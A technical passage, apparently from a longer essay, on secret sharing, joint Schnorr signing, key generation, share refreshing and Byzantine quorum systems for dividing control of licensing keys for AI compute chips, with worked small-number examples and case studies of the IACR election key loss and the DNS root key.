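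Secret sharing is easy for many rules made up of pairs, because the designers can sort the holders into groups so that two holders may authorize together exactly when they belong to different groups. The dealer can then give everyone in a group the same point on a line, using a different point for each group. The groups are {L,S}, {A} and {C} for the wide rule, and {L,S} and {A,C} for the two-sided rule.

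A chain of pairs does not fit this pattern. Suppose the smallest authorized coalitions are {L,S}, {S,A} and {A,C}. The lab cannot authorize with either the ally or the court, so all three would have to be in the same group. But the ally and the court can authorize together, which requires them to be in different groups.

No other method can make the chain's shares as small as the secret. The proof needs only two inequalities, both from *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026). First, if one more share would complete a coalition, that share contains at least h bits the coalition doesn't know, where h is the entropy of the secret. Second, if either of two shares would complete a coalition, the two shares have at least h bits in common that the coalition doesn't know. In the steps below, each letter stands for that holder's share.

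1. The lab and the court cannot authorize until the ally joins, so the ally's share has at least h bits unknown to them. Someone who knows only the lab's share knows no more than they do, so H(A | L) ≥ h.
2. The lab and the ally cannot authorize until the state joins, so H(S | L, A) ≥ h.
3. Adding these results gives H(S, A | L) ≥ 2h. The shares of the state and the ally together contain at least 2h bits that the lab's share does not reveal.
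4. The state can recover the secret with either the lab's share or the ally's. By the second inequality, those two shares have at least h bits in common that the state's share does not contain. The lab's share therefore does reveal at least h bits about the other two.
5. The total is H(S, A) ≥ 2h + h = 3h.

The state's and the ally's shares together are at least three times the size of the secret, so one of them must be at least 1.5 times the secret's size. A dealer can achieve exactly 1.5 by treating the secret as two numbers, k₁ and k₂, and choosing four random numbers r, t, u and v.

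| Holder | Shares of k₁ | Shares of k₂ | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | k₁ − r | u | 2 |
| S | r | k₂ − u and k₂ − v | 3 |
| A | k₁ − r and t | v | 3 |
| C | k₁ − t | k₂ − v | 2 |

Each of the three authorized pairs can recover both secret numbers by addition. The ally stores an extra number for the first and the state stores an extra number for the second, so neither stores more than three numbers for a two-number secret.

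This chain is unsafe in the base case because it lets the lab and the state authorize together. If the chain is reordered so that the smallest authorized coalitions are {L,A}, {A,C} and {C,S}, the rule is one of the sixteen that are both safe and available, and its largest share is the same size. For a 256-bit key, that share would be 384 bits, or 48 bytes instead of 32.

With five participants, it is already harder to determine exactly how large the shares must be. *General versus linear secret sharing under statistical security* (Khazaei, 2026) considers 157 access structures, and for all but 17 of them, linear schemes do as well as the standard inequalities of information theory allow. The paper also shows that five is the smallest number of participants for which non-linear schemes can do better than linear ones if a tiny failure of secrecy or recovery is acceptable. Nobody knows the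 corresponding number for perfect schemes.

### How large shares can become

Researchers have spent decades trying to find out how large shares must be for large groups under the most difficult rules. The early general methods could roughly double the size of a share with each additional holder, and for a long time several researchers suspected that little improvement was possible. Then Liu and Vaikuntanathan (2018), in *Breaking the Circuit-Size Barrier in Secret Sharing*, showed that every rule has a scheme with shares of size about 2^(0.994n) for n holders. The saving was tiny, but it showed that the suspected limit could be beaten. Applebaum and Nir (2021), in *Upslices, Downslices, and Secret-Sharing with Complexity of 1.5n*, reduced the size to about 1.5^n.

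Nir lowered it again in August 2026, and the September revision, *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026), gives about 2^(0.494n). The table converts these results into growth per additional holder and leaves out factors that matter less as groups grow.

| Method | Growth per holder, any scheme | Growth per holder, linear schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1987) | 2 | 2 |
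| Liu and Vaikuntanathan (2018) | 1.992 | 1.999 |
| Applebaum and Nir (2021) | 1.500 | 1.691 |
| Nir (2026) | 1.408 | 1.414 |

In Nir's linear scheme, the dealer divides the holders into a left half and a right half. For every group T in the right half, including the empty one, the dealer chooses a random number called a pad and gives it to the right-half holders who are not in T. Then, for every group U in the left half, the dealer adds to the secret the pads of every group T that would not be authorized when combined with U, and splits this masked secret among the members of U. When U is empty, the masked secret goes to everyone in the right half.

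Suppose an authorized coalition consists of U in the left half and D in the right half. If the pad for some group T hides the secret from U, then U and T together are unauthorized. At least one member of D must therefore be outside T, and that member has the pad, so the coalition can remove every such pad. An unauthorized coalition lacks the pad for the group made up of its own right-half members, and that pad hides every version of the secret the coalition can assemble.

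With n holders, each share contains at most 2^(⌈n/2⌉ − 1) + 1 numbers, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. By a counting argument, almost all rules need shares of nearly this size in any linear scheme.

For schemes in general, the known lower bounds are much weaker. László Csirmaz proved in the 1990s that some rules require a share about n/log n times the size of the secret. In *Secret Sharing Schemes* (Csirmaz, 2008), a set of lecture slides, he posed the problem of improving this bound by at least a factor of log n and suggested trying inequalities beyond Shannon's standard ones. Williamson achieved that improvement in August 2026 using only Shannon's inequalities. For every n that is a multiple of three and at least nine, he constructs a rule under which some share must be at least n/6 + 1/2 times the size of the secret. Shannon's inequalities alone cannot prove a bound that grows faster than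 linearly in n, so closing the gap would require other methods or much better schemes.

Both August 2026 results are preprints, and their authors used AI models to find parts of the arguments. Williamson reports checking the proof line by line.

The gap between these bounds is enormous for large groups but matters little for about ten keyholders. Nir's formula gives at most 17 numbers per holder. If each number is as long as a 256-bit key, a share takes up at most 544 bytes. Even the method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki needs at most 126 pieces per holder for any rule with ten holders, which take up about four kilobytes, so a smart card could store a share of either size.

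Williamson's smallest example shows that share size is a minor concern at this scale. It has nine holders in three groups of three, called X, Y and helpers. Each helper is assigned a different pairing of the X holders with the Y holders. A coalition is authorized if it includes a helper and at least one member of each of that helper's three pairs. In any scheme for this rule, some share must be at least twice the size of the secret. The formula method gives each helper one number and everyone else three, so the largest share in the best possible scheme is between two and three times the size of the secret.

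For a much larger group, the amount each holder must store depends on how the designers write the rule. With sixty holders, Nir's general scheme could require each to store more than 500 million numbers, or about 17 gigabytes for a 256-bit key. But a negotiated rule will usually have a short formula. If sixty officials belong to twelve national teams of five, and the rule requires three officials from each of any eight teams, each official appears in the formula once and stores a single number.

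## Signing compute licenses with shared keys

If an authorized coalition rebuilds a shared key to sign a license, someone can keep a copy. The chips accept every license with a valid signature, so that person can issue licenses alone, whatever the access structure requires. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists key theft as a threat to its design, because a thief could generate unlimited licenses.

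Joint signing avoids this danger. Each holder uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls such a method a threshold scheme, but the method also works for rules that are not thresholds.

### How two holders sign together

Schnorr signatures are among the easiest to compute jointly. A small example uses the two-sided rule, which requires the lab or the state to act with the ally or the court. As before, the key is 5. The lab and the state each hold 9, and the ally and the court each hold 7, so one share from each side adds up to the key (9 + 7 is 5 modulo 11).

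The chips store a public key, which is 2 raised to the power of the secret key, modulo 23. Here the secret key is 5, so the public key is 2⁵ = 32, which reduces to 9 modulo 23. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so arithmetic on the exponents is done modulo 11. With numbers this small, anyone can work backward from 9 to 5. A real secret key has almost 80 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover it from the public key without a large quantum computer.

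The lab and the court sign a license as follows.

1. The lab picks a random number, 3, as a mask and publishes 2³ = 8. The court picks 6 and publishes 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23.
2. They multiply the published values and get 8 × 18 = 144, or 6. A hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable number, converts this 6 and the text of the license into a challenge. Suppose the challenge is 4.
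3. The lab multiplies its share by the challenge and adds its mask: 3 + 4 × 9 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The court does the same and gets 6 + 4 × 7 = 34, or 1.
4. They add the two responses and get 7. The signature consists of the 6 from the second step and this 7.
5. The chip computes 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. It then raises the public key to the power of the challenge and multiplies by the 6 in the signature. Since 9⁴ is 6 modulo 23, this gives 6 × 6 = 36, also 13. The two results match, so the chip accepts the license.

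The lab never learns the court's 7, and neither computes the key. The masks protect the shares only if the holders use each mask once. If the lab used 3 again and the next challenge were 5, its response would be 3 + 5 × 9 = 48, which is 4 modulo 11. Subtracting its earlier response gives 4 − 6 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11, the lab's share.

Signing many licenses at once creates a subtler danger. A corrupt holder who sees the others' published values before choosing its own may be able to combine several signing sessions into a signature on a license that nobody approved. FROST, a protocol for joint Schnorr signatures, prevents this by giving each holder two masks per signature and mixing them in a way that depends on the message.

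Other rules need one extra step, in which each holder multiplies its share by a constant. Under the wide rule, the lab holds 8 and the court holds 3. The lab multiplies its share by 7 and the court by 5, because 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo 11. Each coalition has its own constants, which anyone can calculate from the rule. A holder with several numbers multiplies each by its constant, adds the results and sends a single response, so even a ten-holder rule that gives someone 17 numbers requires no more communication during signing than a simple threshold.

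The software still has to recognise which coalitions are authorized and find their constants. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a post from the cryptography research group cryptobern, describes a rule with 792 minimal quorums. It considers storing the rule as a formula containing thresholds or as a span program instead of listing every quorum, and notes that the speed of checking a coalition depends on this choice.

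The type of signature matters more. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a widely used standard in which the signer divides by the mask. In joint signing, no holder knows the whole mask or the whole key, so the holders have to multiply hidden numbers as well as add them. If they did this directly with points on a line, the product would lie on a curve, and they would need three points to finish. The wide rule has only three different points, so no pair could sign. Newer protocols keep the required number of signers at two by using encryption or oblivious transfer for the multiplication, but they require more computation and messages. Petrie allows for other signature algorithms, so a designer could also replace ECDSA with Schnorr.

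### What the chip does with a license

In Petrie's design, each security block on a chip controls a small but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever may authorize the chip. That party signs a license for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

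The block stops by default because Petrie thinks no "off" signal could reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a data center that loses electricity needs new licenses before it can resume work. A license runs out after a set amount of use, not on a set date, so refusing a new license takes effect only when the chip has used up its earlier ones.

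Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. These are estimates for a design on paper.

Petrie leaves open who authorizes, although he suggests domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement. As a defence against key theft, he recommends that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the key. He doesn't work out what this would demand of them. His estimate of how often nonces might repeat assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. That is two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. (His total of 36 trillion licenses over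 five years is ten times what these numbers give, and fits 10,000 blocks per chip.)

No judge could consider that many requests, so a human keyholder would have to approve a general policy and let a computer sign whatever complied with it. Alternatively, a data center could use a hash tree to combine a bundle of nonces into one short fingerprint, and the holders would sign only the fingerprint. Petrie's design does not include this. Each block would need extra circuits and about thirty more hash values to check that its own nonce was in a bundle of a billion. Holders would also need to see all the nonces, because they could not tell from the fingerprint how many it covers.

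A random nonce also does not identify the chip, so the holders cannot tell whether a request comes from a registered data center or a stolen chip. They can limit total computing by counting licenses, but they cannot control where it happens.

Petrie describes an alternative for designers who distrust random number generators, in which the block builds each nonce from a permanent identification number and a counter. A license for one block then works only in that block, so the holders could refuse to license any block on a stolen chip. But future nonces would be predictable, so a coalition could sign licenses months ahead and store them. The stored licenses could keep chips running in an emergency, or let a corrupt coalition keep using the chips after it had lost its keys.

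### Separate signatures or one joint signature

Designers can enforce an access structure without any secret sharing. Each holder has an ordinary key of its own, and the chip stores all the public keys together with the formula. For the wide rule, the chip checks the signatures on a license and evaluates

(A and C) or ((L or S) and (A or C)).

With a joint signature, the chip stores one public key and no information about the formula. The way the holders have divided the secret key enforces the rule.

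| | Separate signatures | One joint signature |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on the chip | Every holder's public key and the formula | One public key |
| Evidence of who signed | In the license itself | Only in the holders' records |
| Changing the rule | Requires new chips or an update mechanism | Requires new shares |
| Signing | Each holder signs alone | Holders exchange messages |

The formula adds very little to the chip. The wide rule needs five logic gates, while checking an ECDSA signature takes about 9,000. A block could use the same circuit to check two signatures one after the other, which takes more time but little extra space. The additional public keys take up some space in every block, and licenses get longer. For four holders, chip complexity is therefore a weak reason to prefer joint signing, but it becomes a stronger one if the rule involves dozens of officials.

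Separate signatures make it easier to hold people responsible. If someone issues an improper license, investigators can see which keys signed it, and a court that refused can point to its missing signature. A joint signature looks the same whichever coalition produced it, so under the wide rule any of five pairs could be responsible. Holders could keep signed records of their approvals, but a corrupt coalition would not make any.

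This visibility also helps anyone trying to bribe or coerce a keyholder. A joint signature gives them less proof of what the keyholder did, although another member of the coalition could still tell them. In a dispute between public institutions, I expect knowing who is responsible to matter more than secrecy, but an ally under military pressure might disagree.

The two methods differ most when the holders want to change the rule. Petrie would wire the public keys permanently into the circuit so that nobody could tamper with them. With separate signatures, the list of holders and the formula would then be fixed for the life of the chip. If the ally left, its key would still work, and the chip would reject its successor's. Designers could let the chip accept updates, but they would then need a rule for who may sign them. With joint signing, the holders can divide the same secret key in a new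 way without changing the chips.

That flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to check who can sign. An auditor who examines the circuit can read a stored formula, but can't tell from a single public key who holds shares or which coalitions can use them. Neither method stops two coalitions from signing conflicting licenses, which is the problem quorum systems address.

### Creating a key that nobody has held

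A dealer might keep a copy of the key. The holders can avoid relying on one by using distributed key generation, in which each holder picks a random number and splits it into shares for the whole group. The key is the sum of these numbers, which nobody ever calculates.

For the wide rule, each holder picks a random line. The holder sends the line's value at x = 1 to the lab and the state, its value at x = 2 to the ally and its value at x = 3 to the court. Everyone adds up the values they receive, modulo 11.

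| Holder who picks the line | Line | Sent to L and S | Sent to A | Sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| State | 6 + 4x | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Ally | 10 + 7x | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Court | 9 + 2x | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 + 3x | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The totals are the same shares that a dealer produced earlier for the key 5. The lab and the state together know their own two lines, but only one point on each of the others. The ally's and the court's starting numbers could still be anything, so the key could also be anything.

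A corrupt holder might send values that don't fit on one line. Verifiable secret sharing detects this. In Paul Feldman's 1987 method, each holder also publishes 2 raised to the power of each number in its line. For the line 2 + x, the lab publishes 2² = 4 and 2¹ = 2. The court, which received 5, computes 2⁵ = 32, or 9 modulo 23, and checks it against the published numbers, which give 4 × 2³ = 32, also 9. If the lab had sent 6 instead, the court would have got 2⁶ = 64, or 18 modulo 23, which doesn't match 9.

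The court can then complain, and the lab must publish the disputed value for everyone to check. Smith and Stiglic's coin-flipping test serves the same purpose and works regardless of an attacker's computing power. Feldman's check needs only one message from each dealer but fails if someone can compute the exponents from the published powers. The chips' public key would fail in the same way, so this weakness matters little here.

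The public key for the chips is the product of the first number that each of the four holders publishes. A holder who published last could choose its line to influence that key, so careful protocols require all holders to commit to their values before anyone reveals them.

### Work toward standards

Hardware makers would probably want a reviewed standard before building chips around these schemes, and none is close. NIST published the final version of its call for threshold schemes on 20 January 2026, and its notes on joint Schnorr signatures have been a draft since August 2022 (NIST). The call, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026), asks for complete specifications and open-source code. It should lead to public analysis and a report that may recommend further steps.

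Teams must first submit a short preview. NIST (2026) lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended with talks on 13 October. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for complete packages only after those talks, and its page still listed no deadlines when the last preview revisions arrived. The previews include FROST and several protocols for joint ECDSA, distributed key generation and verifiable sharing.

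The Threshold Call's security requirements suit keyholders who may face determined attackers. Submitters must prove their schemes secure against participants who break the protocol's rules, and must at least argue that the schemes withstand an attacker who chooses targets while the protocol is running (Brandao, 2025, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*).

Most entries assume a threshold, but the wide rule can run on a "two of three" protocol without new cryptography, because the lab and the state hold the same share. Less regular rules would need a new security proof, because a proof for thresholds doesn't automatically cover them.

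Petrie proposes giving each chip several kinds of security block, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not unlock it, and the list also covers some of these kinds. Some blocks would use signatures that resist quantum computers, and at least three previews propose joint signing for ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for such signatures. Other blocks would use the AES cipher and hold the same secret key as the authorizer, and two teams propose ways to compute AES jointly. The holders would need shares of a separate key for each kind of block.

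Petrie's simplest variant uses no cryptography on the chip. Each block contains 10,000 secret bits, and its nonce selects 50 of them. The holders can use plain secret sharing, with each bit shared separately, and rebuild only the 50 selected bits, which leaves the others secret. A license reveals those 50 bits anyway, so rebuilding them gives nobody lasting power to issue licenses.

### Refreshing shares and replacing holders

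An attacker might copy the lab's share this year and the court's share next year. If the shares never change, the two copies are enough to sign under the wide rule, even though the attacker never controlled both holders at once. Holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares regularly without changing the key.

To refresh the earlier shares of 8, 8, 0 and 3, the holders add a line through the origin, such as 2x. The lab and the state each add 2, the ally adds 4 and the court adds 6, which gives 10, 10, 4 and 9. The key is still 5 because the added line is 0 at x = 0. As with key generation, each holder contributes a random line so that nobody controls the result.

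Suppose the attacker copied the lab's 8 before the refresh and the court's 9 afterward. The two values lie on different lines, so every possible key remains equally likely. The attacker now must corrupt an authorized coalition between one refresh and the next. A holder whom the attacker still controls during a refresh counts as corrupt in both periods.

Refreshing the shares can reduce the risk of theft considerably. In the earlier probability test, each holder had a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, and the wide rule failed with probability 4.4% when there was no common cause. That 0.1 can also be read as the chance that a thief copies a given share during a year. If the holders refresh every three months and each refresh shuts the thief out, the chance that the thief copies a given share in any one quarter is about 0.026. The chance of collecting enough shares in one quarter is then about 0.33%,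 or 1.3% over the year. Refreshing doesn't protect against a holder whose leaders are permanently corrupt.

Old shares remain dangerous because the key has not changed. If the court leaves its old share, 3, in a backup, an attacker who has the lab's old share, 8, can still combine them and recover the key, 5. The holders have to destroy every copy of their old shares, including backups, but no holder can prove to the others that it has done so. Hardware that never exports its shares would help, but the other holders would then have to trust the hardware.

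The same difficulty limits how far joint signing can change a rule. Suppose the holders replace the wide rule with the narrow one, so that {L,A}, {L,C}, {S,A} and {S,C} lose their authority. Even after the holders divide the key under the new rule, any of these pairs can still sign if both members keep their old shares. To prevent this, at least one member of each pair has to destroy its old share, so either the lab and the state must both do so or the ally and the court must. Since the lab and the state are the suspected pair, the change relies on the ally and the court to destroy theirs.

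Replacing a holder works similarly. If the ally leaves and another country takes its place, the remaining holders create new shares for themselves and the newcomer. The former ally may keep its old share, and under the wide rule it could authorize with any one of the other three, so all three must destroy their old shares. Loosening a rule is easier because old shares don't let a coalition do anything the new rule forbids.

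### A lost key at the IACR

Holders can also lose their shares by accident. This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee irretrievably lost his part through what IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association could not recover the result, so it cancelled the election and held a new one from 21 November to 20 December.

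Because the rule required all three parts, no two trustees could secretly read the votes, as its designers intended. But it also let any one trustee block the decryption, and a lost key blocks it permanently. For the new election the association chose a "two of three" rule, which still works if one key is lost but lets two trustees collude to read the votes.

Suppose each part has a 1% chance of being lost, which is again an illustrative figure. The first rule then fails about 3% of the time and the second about 0.03%. For the four compute keyholders, a rule requiring every signature would fail 3.9% of the time, the narrow rule about 0.05% and the wide rule about 0.01%.

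The consequences would be worse for chips, because an association can repeat an election with a new key, but chips with a permanent public key cannot accept one. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the authorization key would disable them permanently. With joint signing, destroying the shares of a blocking set is enough. Under the wide rule, if both the ally and the court lost their shares, the lab and the state could never license the chips again, even if both were honest.

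As long as the remaining holders form an authorized coalition, they can replace a lost share without rebuilding the key. Suppose the court loses its 3. The three points lie on a line, so the court's value is twice the ally's minus the lab's, or 2 × 0 − 8, which is 3 modulo 11. The lab and the ally can help without revealing their own shares:

1. The lab has to contribute −8, or 3. It splits this into 6 + 8, keeps the 6 and gives the 8 to the ally.
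2. The ally has to contribute 0. It splits this into 4 + 7, keeps the 4 and gives the 7 to the lab.
3. The lab sends the court 6 + 7 = 13, or 2. The ally sends 4 + 8 = 12, or 1.
4. The court adds 2 and 1 and has its 3 again.

Each message to the court contains a random part, so the court learns only its own share. The holders should send these messages promptly, because a second loss might leave no authorized coalition.

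### Guarding the root key of the internet

The longest-running public example of divided control is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The key lets computers check that answers from the top level of DNS are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key for ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names.

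The key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing it. Activating a module requires three of seven "crypto officers", who must come from separate organizations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer brings a physical key to a safe deposit box, which contains a smart card for the module. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for all the cards, so protection comes from the locked boxes and the witnesses.

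Each module contains the whole key and checks the three-of-seven rule itself, so this is not joint signing. Anyone who defeated a module's defences would have the whole key. The officers also don't have sole control, because the modules and cards stay in PTI's facilities. In practice the rule is "PTI and any three of seven officers", which gives PTI a veto.

The ceremony also lets people see what they are signing. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the staff start a laptop from a read-only disc, activate the module with the officers' cards and load the signing request from a USB drive. The program then displays the keys it is about to sign and the signatures' validity dates. This process is feasible because there are only a few requests. Such a ceremony could approve a policy for compute licenses, or a new set of shares, but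 not billions of individual nonces.

The policy uses real secret sharing for backups. The backup copies of the root key are encrypted with another key, which is split among seven more people, any five of whom can recover it. The policy makes recovery from backup harder to authorize than routine signing because recovery can put the root key into a new device. Losing three shares would leave too few to recover the encryption key, and the policy requires a recovery procedure once two are missing. Each shareholder must also prove every year that they still have their share. Such a check, at the right time, might have revealed the IACR trustee's loss before the vote.

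Some officers and shareholders served from 2010 until 2024 or 2025, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* records who has filled each position. Replacing an officer mainly means handing over or changing the key to a deposit box. A recovery share is harder to hand over safely, because any copy the former holder made would keep working until the operator created new shares.

If staff use temporary shares to transport a new key, the policy requires them to destroy those shares before the key enters use. If they lose track of a backup device in transit, they must treat the key on it as compromised and never use it. After a new root key replaces an old one, the old key stays in storage for 30 days, and staff destroy it at the next ceremony at each site.

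Signatures on the root zone's keys may last at most 21 days, but the operator can prepare them up to 180 days before they expire, so the internet keeps working when a few officers are missing. Compute keyholders who wanted a similar reserve would have to give chips larger allowances in advance or use predictable nonces, which would also let a corrupt coalition stockpile licenses.

The DNS operator can also retire a key by publishing a new one, which computers then accept. Petrie's chips could switch keys only if their designers gave them a way to accept new public keys, or wired in a spare public key and had the holders store shares of the matching private key. A spare would protect against the loss of the first private key, but an attacker who collected enough shares of either private key could license the chips.

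## Quorum systems and conflicting authorizations

Joint signing stops a corrupt coalition from signing by itself, but it does not stop two authorized coalitions from signing conflicting authorizations. Under the wide rule, the lab (L) and the ally (A) could approve one update to the rules on the chips while the state (S) and the court (C) approve another. Both updates would have valid signatures, and a data center that received both could install whichever it preferred. The same two pairs could each grant 60% of the same compute budget. All four holders might be honest and not know what the other pair was signing.

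Any two of the narrow rule's authorized coalitions have a member in common, which prevents this as long as that member is honest. A corrupt ally could sign one update with the court and a different one with the lab and the state, without telling either group about the other. Computer scientists call this equivocation. A rule can pass the safety test and still allow it, because the ally never authorizes anything without honest co-signers.

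### How much overlap is enough

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out how much two coalitions have to overlap. They studied data copied across several servers, some of which may be "Byzantine", meaning they may misbehave in any way, including by lying. One of their examples is a database of public-key certificates. A corrupt server can't forge a certificate, because an authority signs each one, but it can hide that the authority has revoked one.

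A quorum is a coalition whose agreement is enough for a holder to treat a decision as made. For signed data, Malkhi and Reiter set two requirements, which apply to all quorums Q₁ and Q₂ and every corrupt coalition B:

- Consistency: Q₁ and Q₂ share at least one holder outside B, or in symbols, Q₁ ∩ Q₂ ⊄ B.
- Availability: at least one quorum has no members in B.

The availability test is the same as for licenses. Consistency is stricter than safety and implies it, because applying the consistency test to a quorum and itself shows that no corrupt coalition contains all of its members.

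The holders use the overlap by numbering their decisions, and an honest holder signs at most one version of each. Two versions of decision 17 can't both have quorums, because some honest holder would have had to sign both. Each holder therefore needs a permanent record of what it has signed. A court that restored its computer from a backup made before it signed decision 17 might sign a second version in good faith.

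*Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system symmetric because all participants use the same list of corrupt coalitions.

### Why three corrupt coalitions must not cover everyone

Such a quorum system exists exactly when the adversary structure satisfies Q3, meaning that no three corrupt coalitions together include every holder. Malkhi and Reiter state this result without proof, but their proof for unsigned data is easy to adapt.

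Suppose first that Q3 fails, so that B₁, B₂ and B₃ together include everyone.

1. Availability requires a quorum Q₁ with no members in B₁ and a quorum Q₂ with no members in B₂.
2. Any holder in both quorums is outside B₁ and B₂, so it must belong to B₃.
3. The overlap of Q₁ and Q₂ therefore lies inside B₃, and consistency fails.

Now suppose that Q3 holds, and let the quorums be the complements of the largest corrupt coalitions.

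1. The complement of a corrupt coalition has no members in it, so the system is available.
2. The quorums that leave out B₁ and B₂ overlap in all the holders who are outside both.
3. If that overlap lay inside a corrupt coalition B₃, then B₁, B₂ and B₃ would include everyone, which Q3 rules out. The system is therefore consistent.

The count includes three coalitions, even though only one of them is ever corrupt, because Malkhi and Reiter set no limit on how long a message may take. The holders therefore can't tell a refusal from a delay, and must be able to decide when either B₁ or B₂ is missing. In the worst case, B₁ is honest but late for one decision, B₂ is honest but late for the conflicting one, and B₃ is corrupt and signs both.

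If any *f* of *n* holders might be corrupt, three corrupt coalitions can include everyone exactly when 3*f* ≥ *n*, so Q3 becomes *n* > 3*f*. Counting signatures gives the same answer. Two quorums of size *q* share at least 2*q* − *n* holders, which must be more than *f*, and *q* can be at most *n* − *f* if a quorum is to remain when *f* holders refuse. Together these conditions give

*n* + *f* < 2*q* ≤ 2*n* − 2*f*,

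and therefore *n* > 3*f*. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses this calculation for groups of AI agents that approve actions together. It warns against simple majorities, because two majorities may have only one member in common, and that member could approve two incompatible acts.

### Repairing the base case with a fifth holder

The base case satisfies Q2 but not Q3, because {L,S}, {A} and {C} together include everyone. Its holders can have a safe and available rule for licenses, but they can't have a Byzantine quorum system. Under the narrow rule, the smallest authorized coalitions are {A,C}, {L,S,A} and {L,S,C}. Their pairwise overlaps are {A}, {C} and {L,S}, which are exactly the coalitions that might be corrupt.

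The designers could assume that one holder is always honest. If that holder were the court, {A,C} and {L,S,C} would work as quorums, but the court could then veto any decision.

They could instead add a second court, D, that might be corrupt, but only on its own. The largest corrupt coalitions are then {L,S}, {A}, {C} and {D}, and any three of them leave out at least one of the five holders. The four quorums are the complements of these coalitions. The table shows where each pair of quorums overlaps.

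| | {L,S,C,D} | {L,S,A,D} | {L,S,A,C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,C,D} | {C,D} | {A,D} | {A,C} |
| {L,S,C,D} | | {L,S,D} | {L,S,C} |
| {L,S,A,D} | | | {L,S,A} |

None of the six overlaps between quorums lies entirely within a corrupt coalition, so every pair of quorums shares an honest holder. A threshold rule would need more holders to guarantee this, at least seven with any five as a quorum, because to withstand the lab and the state together it would have to withstand any two holders.

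Some of these quorums are larger than necessary. Malkhi and Reiter consider servers that fall into at least four groups, only one of which might be corrupt at a time, and let fixed representatives act for each group. The lab could represent itself and the state, so that any three of L, A, C and D would be a quorum. The representative has to be the same every time. If the lab signed in one quorum and the state in another, the two quorums could be {L,C,D} and {S,A,D}, which share only D, and D might be corrupt.

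The illustrative probabilities from the earlier test show what is at stake. Each holder, now including D, has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, and there is a 0.05 chance that a common cause corrupts the lab and the state together. Corrupt holders can produce conflicting decisions if they include the whole overlap of two quorums. Under the narrow rule, a corrupt ally, a corrupt court, or a corrupt lab and state would be enough. The chance of this is

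0.95 × (1 − 0.9² × 0.99) + 0.05 × 1 = 0.238, or about 23.8%.

| Rule | Chance that corrupt holders can cause a conflict | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, four holders | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| Four quorums, five holders | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| Any three of L, A, C and D | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The fifth holder makes conflicts much less likely but deadlock somewhat more likely. Leaving out the state's signature reverses part of both changes.

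These gains depend on where D comes from. A second court in the same country might answer to the same judicial leadership as C. If the two could be corrupt together, {C,D}, {L,S} and {A} would cover every keyholder, and Q3 would fail. A court in the ally's country would have the same problem if the ally's government could control it. Q3 would still hold if the state could corrupt D, as long as the state could never control D and the lab at the same time. An international court, or one in a third country, might be the best candidate.

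*Agentic Architecture* adds that admission to a quorum must not depend on any attribute an adversary can issue to itself. For compute, a head of state who could certify new bodies as independent courts could also supply a compliant D.

### Calculating together without revealing data

Keyholders may also need multi-party computation, for example to add up confidential figures on chip use and reveal only the total. Hirt and Maurer proved, in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* and earlier work, that this requires Q2 when corrupt holders only observe and Q3 when they deviate from the protocol. If the holders have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error, Q2 is enough even when corrupt holders deviate.

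A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Without one, holders who deviate can send different messages to different people, much as the corrupt ally did with its two updates.

With only Q2, the holders need both the broadcast channel and the tolerance for error. Fitzi and colleagues showed that holders who accept no error need Q3 even with a broadcast channel. Holders who accept a small error but have no broadcast channel also need Q3, because they would have to create the channel themselves, and three parties cannot do so when any one of them might be corrupt.

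That impossibility comes from "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Its base case has the same form, with the lab and the state acting as one party. Suppose the ally has to announce an update, and it tells the court X but tells the lab and the state Y. The court and the other two then compare what they heard.

- The lab and the state heard Y from the ally, and the court says it heard X. They would see the same messages if the ally were honest and the court were lying, in which case they should accept Y.
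- The court heard X from the ally, and the lab and the state say they heard Y. It would see the same messages if the ally were honest and they were lying, so it should accept X.

The honest holders therefore accept different updates. Exchanging more unsigned messages doesn't help.

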